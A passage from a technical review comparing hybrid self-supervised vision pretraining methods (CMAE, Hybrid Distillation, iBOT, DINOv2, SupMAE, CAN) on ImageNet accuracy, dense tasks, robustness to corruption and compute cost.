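If two random crops overlap by a third and one has only 49 visible patches, about 16 of those patches show content found in both crops. The main encoder might receive a few patches from a cat's ear and have to match them to a view of its back. To address this, Huang and colleagues align the views by taking both from the same slightly enlarged crop and shifting one relative to the other by at most 31 pixels.

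The feature decoder addresses a different mismatch, between the features of a few visible patches and those of a whole image. It fills in features for the hidden patches before the contrastive comparison. Like the pixel decoder, it is discarded after pretraining.

Most of the gain over random crops comes from aligning the two views rather than from shifting them. In a separate test, accuracy was 83.3% with random crops, 83.7% with no shift and 83.8% with shifts of up to 31 pixels. Without a shift, the two views show the same region and differ only in masking and color. A contrastive loss can therefore help MAE without matching different parts of an object.

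Hermann and colleagues' results suggest that random crops push a network toward texture. If so, CMAE's aligned views should do this less, because they share the object's outline. Huang and colleagues didn't measure shape bias, but comparing CMAE with and without alignment would be a good test of this.

CMAE also treats color distortions differently from other contrastive methods. Only the averaged encoder receives distorted colors during pretraining, so the main encoder, which is kept for later tasks, never has to reconstruct them. Adding these distortions raised accuracy from 83.4% to 83.8%. Testing CMAE on lowered contrast would be interesting, since any robustness it had couldn't come from pretraining the main encoder on low-contrast images. Huang and colleagues report no results on corrupted images.

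### Segmentation and object detection

After 1,600 epochs, CMAE leads MAE by 1.1 points on ImageNet (84.7% vs. 83.6%) and by 2.9 points on ADE20K (51.0 vs. 48.1 mIoU). Accuracy and mIoU points aren't directly comparable, but other hybrids also gain more on dense tasks than on classification.

The pattern is clearest in Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Distillation*, who combine two finished networks instead of two pretraining tasks. A new ViT, the student, learns from an MAE and from a network trained with labels (DeiT) or captions (CLIP). From DeiT or CLIP it copies the output features of the last layer. From MAE it copies how strongly each token's query matches every other token's key in the two layers before that. For a 12-layer network, with $F$ for features and $R = qk^{\top}$ for these token relations, the loss is roughly

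$$\mathcal{L} = D\big(F_{12}^{\text{student}}, F_{12}^{\text{teacher}}\big) + \alpha \sum_{l=10}^{11} D\big(R_{l}^{\text{student}}, R_{l}^{\text{MAE}}\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between its two arguments and $\alpha = 1$. The idea is to keep MAE's varied attention in the layers where it would otherwise become homogeneous, and to end with features that separate images well.

The table compares students with one teacher and students with two. Detection scores are average precision on COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes:

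| Teachers | ImageNet (%) | COCO detection | ADE20K (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 82.0 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| MAE | 83.7 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| CLIP | 84.8 | 49.5 | 50.3 |
| DeiT and MAE | 83.7 | 50.3 | 49.1 |
| CLIP and MAE | 85.1 | 50.6 | 51.5 |

Adding DeiT to MAE leaves ImageNet accuracy unchanged but raises detection by 1.2 points and segmentation by 1.3. Shi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet accuracy stays the same because the student had already learned from ImageNet images.

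The improvement evidently comes from something useful in MAE's token relations that DeiT's lack, not just from having an extra loss. In a shorter experiment, a student that copied only DeiT's features scored 47.5 on detection. Also copying DeiT's token relations lowered the score to 46.8, while copying MAE's instead raised it to 50.0.

Unlike these teachers, DINO learned by matching views of unlabeled photographs. Shi and colleagues tested it in an appendix. A student of DINO alone scored 47.5 on detection, a student of MAE alone 49.1, and a student of both 49.6. Combining the two families that Park and colleagues compared therefore gained only half a point over the better single teacher. Shi and colleagues attribute the small gain to DINO's features, which they consider less discriminative than those of DeiT and CLIP.

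### Which layers should learn from masking?

Park and colleagues propose applying masked image modeling in the early layers and contrastive learning in the late ones, because that is where each seems to matter most. But in Shi and colleagues' experiments, detection improved more when the student copied MAE's token relations in later layers. Copying them in layers 1 to 3 gave a detection score of 47.4, no better than without MAE. The score was 48.3 with layers 5 to 7 and 50.0 with layers 10 and 11.

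The early layers of a DeiT or CLIP student may already have varied attention, so MAE would have little to add there. Attention becomes homogeneous in the late layers, so MAE's relations can change more there. Park and colleagues' idea could still work when a network learns from scratch with both losses, since copying a finished network is a different task. But a layer that matters for one objective doesn't necessarily benefit most from that objective when the two are combined.

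### Predicting features instead of pixels

iBOT, DINOv2 and DINOv3 combine self-distillation with another form of masked prediction. They keep DINO's loss on the class token and add one for the hidden patches. Let $u$ be a view and $\tilde{u}$ the same view with the patches in $M$ hidden. The patch loss has the general form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} H\big(P_t(u)_i,\; P_s(\tilde{u})_i\big),$$

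where $P_t(u)_i$ is the probability distribution that the teacher outputs for patch $i$ and $P_s(\tilde{u})_i$ is the student's. The teacher receives the whole view, so it can base its output on the patch that the student is missing.

In MAE, the target is the exact color of every pixel in a patch. Two patches of ginger fur can have quite different pixels if their hairs are in different places, and a network that predicts one in place of the other makes a large error. If the target is instead a teacher network's output, it might be nearly the same for both patches, say 90% and 88% for the same entry. The student then has to work out that the patch contains fur, but not where each hair lies. This target can still describe a texture such as ginger fur, but it needn't contain fine pixel detail.

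This difference seems to affect attention. Shi and colleagues trained a network to predict hidden patches as SimMIM does, but with DeiT or CLIP features as targets. Its attention was no more varied than that of a network trained to copy the same features without masking. They conclude that the varied attention of masked networks comes mainly from low-level targets such as pixels. The result may not fully apply to iBOT, because its teacher changes along with the student during training, whereas DeiT and CLIP were already trained. But it is consistent with Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues' finding that attention in DINOv3 broadens in the late layers despite the patch loss.

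If DINOv2 or DINOv3 is robust, and a network trained the same way without the patch loss is less so, that would be evidence that masked feature prediction adds robustness. It wouldn't show that learning pixel-level texture does, because neither DINOv2 nor DINOv3 predicts pixels.

Comparisons between published networks suggest that the patch loss helps with dense tasks, but they can't isolate its effect. In the results that Huang and colleagues collected, iBOT scores 84.0% on ImageNet and 50.0 on ADE20K, while DINO scores 82.8% and 47.2. But iBOT was pretrained for 1,600 epochs, compared with 300 for DINO's ImageNet result and 400 for its ADE20K result. DINOv2 also differs from DINO in its training data. Scardecchia credits DINOv2's general-purpose features to a large, diverse and carefully selected set of images as well as to the training method.

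In one small comparison, Lu and colleagues trained and tested networks on the same noise without their curriculum. iBOT and DINOv2 were slightly less accurate than DINO, so the patch loss brought no advantage there, although DINOv2 was still improving quickly when training stopped. The FastDINOv2 results also show that networks trained with DINOv2's combined loss can lose a lot of accuracy under noise and blur.

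### Are combined networks more robust to corruption?

There is a reason to expect some benefit. Suppose three classifiers add up evidence for "cat" from the low and high frequencies of a photograph, and a corruption multiplies the evidence from one band by −0.5:

| Classifier | Low band | High band | Total if the high band is corrupted | Total if the low band is corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly high frequencies | 1 | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
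| Mostly low frequencies | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Balanced | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A positive total means the right answer. The balanced classifier is right in both cases, and each of the other two is wrong in one. But a combined pretraining loss doesn't guarantee a balanced classifier, because fine-tuning can still put most of the weight on one band. Noise that disturbs both bands could make all three classifiers wrong.

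Liang, Li and Marculescu (2022), in *SupMAE*, tested a combined network on ImageNet-C, though its image-level loss uses labels instead of view matching. SupMAE hides 75% of the patches and reconstructs them as MAE does. It also averages the encoder's outputs for the visible patches and predicts the image's class from the result. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}.$$

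Combining the two objectives improves accuracy on intact images. After 200 epochs of pretraining, fine-tuning accuracy was 82.4% with reconstruction alone, 79.9% with classification alone and 83.1% with both. Under linear probing, the figures were 58.0%, 59.9% and 70.1%, respectively.

For the robustness tests, Liang and colleagues used a ViT-B with 400 epochs of pretraining, which they then fine-tuned on intact images:

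| Test images | MAE | DeiT | SupMAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (%) | 83.6 | 81.8 | 83.6 |
| ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | 51.7 | 47.4 | 48.1 |
| ImageNet-A (%) | 35.9 | 27.9 | 35.5 |
| Renditions (%) | 48.3 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Sketches (%) | 34.5 | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| Average score for the four altered sets | 41.8 | 39.5 | 43.6 |

SupMAE's average is 1.8 points higher than MAE's, and about half of that lead comes from ImageNet-C. Liang and colleagues include ImageNet-C in the average as 100 minus the mCE, which isn't an accuracy, so the separate results are easier to interpret.

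On renditions and sketches, SupMAE beats both MAE and DeiT. On the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, it improves on MAE by 3.6 and closes most of the gap to DeiT, but it remains slightly behind DeiT, which learned from labels alone.

SupMAE's pretraining uses only random crops, so distortions during pretraining can't explain its improvement over MAE. This supports the idea that an image-level target by itself makes a masked network more robust. But SupMAE also trains on labels for 400 epochs before fine-tuning, while MAE uses labels only during fine-tuning, so the longer training on labels could explain the improvement. A contrastive loss might not have the same effect.

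SupMAE's improvement over MAE may also be smaller than it looks. Liang and colleagues measured DeiT's mCE themselves and got 47.4, but Bachmann and colleagues reported 49.7. Liang and colleagues may have copied their MAE figure from He and colleagues' paper, which reports the same number. If their own measurements are 2.3 too low compared with other papers, SupMAE's lead shrinks from 3.6 to 1.3. Liang and colleagues also don't give separate errors for noise, blur and contrast, so we can't tell from this result whether the label loss changed the network's sensitivity to particular frequencies.

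Mishra and colleagues describe CAN as more robust than SimCLR and MAE, but they base this on a different kind of test. They report results on seven sets of images and name six: the original ImageNet validation set, the same set with corrected labels, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, renditions and ObjectNet. ImageNet-C isn't among those six. CAN outperforms SimCLR and MAE in nearly all cases, which is good evidence that it handles new photographs and unusual viewpoints better, but little evidence about noise or blur. Even good results on noisy images would be ambiguous, because CAN trains on images with added noise.

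### Compared with longer training, more data and larger networks

On intact images, combining the objectives can help more than training longer. CMAE reaches 83.8% accuracy after 300 epochs, slightly above MAE after 1,600. Each CMAE epoch takes more compute because the averaged encoder processes all 196 patches. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, the encoders' work per image rises from 3 × 49 = 147 patch passes in MAE to 147 + 196 = 343 in CMAE. By this rough count, which ignores the decoders, 300 epochs of CMAE take about as much compute as 700 of MAE, which is still less than half of MAE's 1,600.

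SupMAE mainly saves training time. It needs 400 epochs to match the accuracy that MAE reaches after 1,600, and its total training takes about a third as long. Extending its pretraining to 800 epochs brought almost no further gain.

With CAN, the benefit grew with the length of training. Mishra and colleagues pretrained ViT-Ls on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million varied images, and measured linear probing accuracy on ImageNet. They count epochs in units of ImageNet's size:

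| Method | 800 epochs (%) | 1,600 epochs (%) | 5,000 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 72.6 | 73.1 | 73.4 |
| CAN | 72.8 | 74.3 | 75.4 |

CAN's lead over SimCLR increases from 0.2 points to 2.0. Enlarging the network from a ViT-B to a ViT-L has a stronger effect, raising CAN's accuracy after 800 epochs from 67.1% to 72.8%. More data doesn't always help. CAN's ViT-L had a linear probing accuracy of 76.2% after 800 epochs on ImageNet, higher than after 5,000 epochs on JFT-300M, probably because ImageNet images suit an ImageNet test better.

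Model size also matters more than combining objectives for robustness to corruptions. With a ViT-B, adding a label loss lowered MAE's mCE by at most 3.6, whereas He and colleagues lowered it by 9.9 by keeping MAE's objective and switching to a ViT-L. Changing the reconstruction task can also lower mCE more than adding a second loss. In the study of masked frequency modeling, a ViT-B pretrained on super-resolution alone had an mCE 6.0 lower than MAE's.
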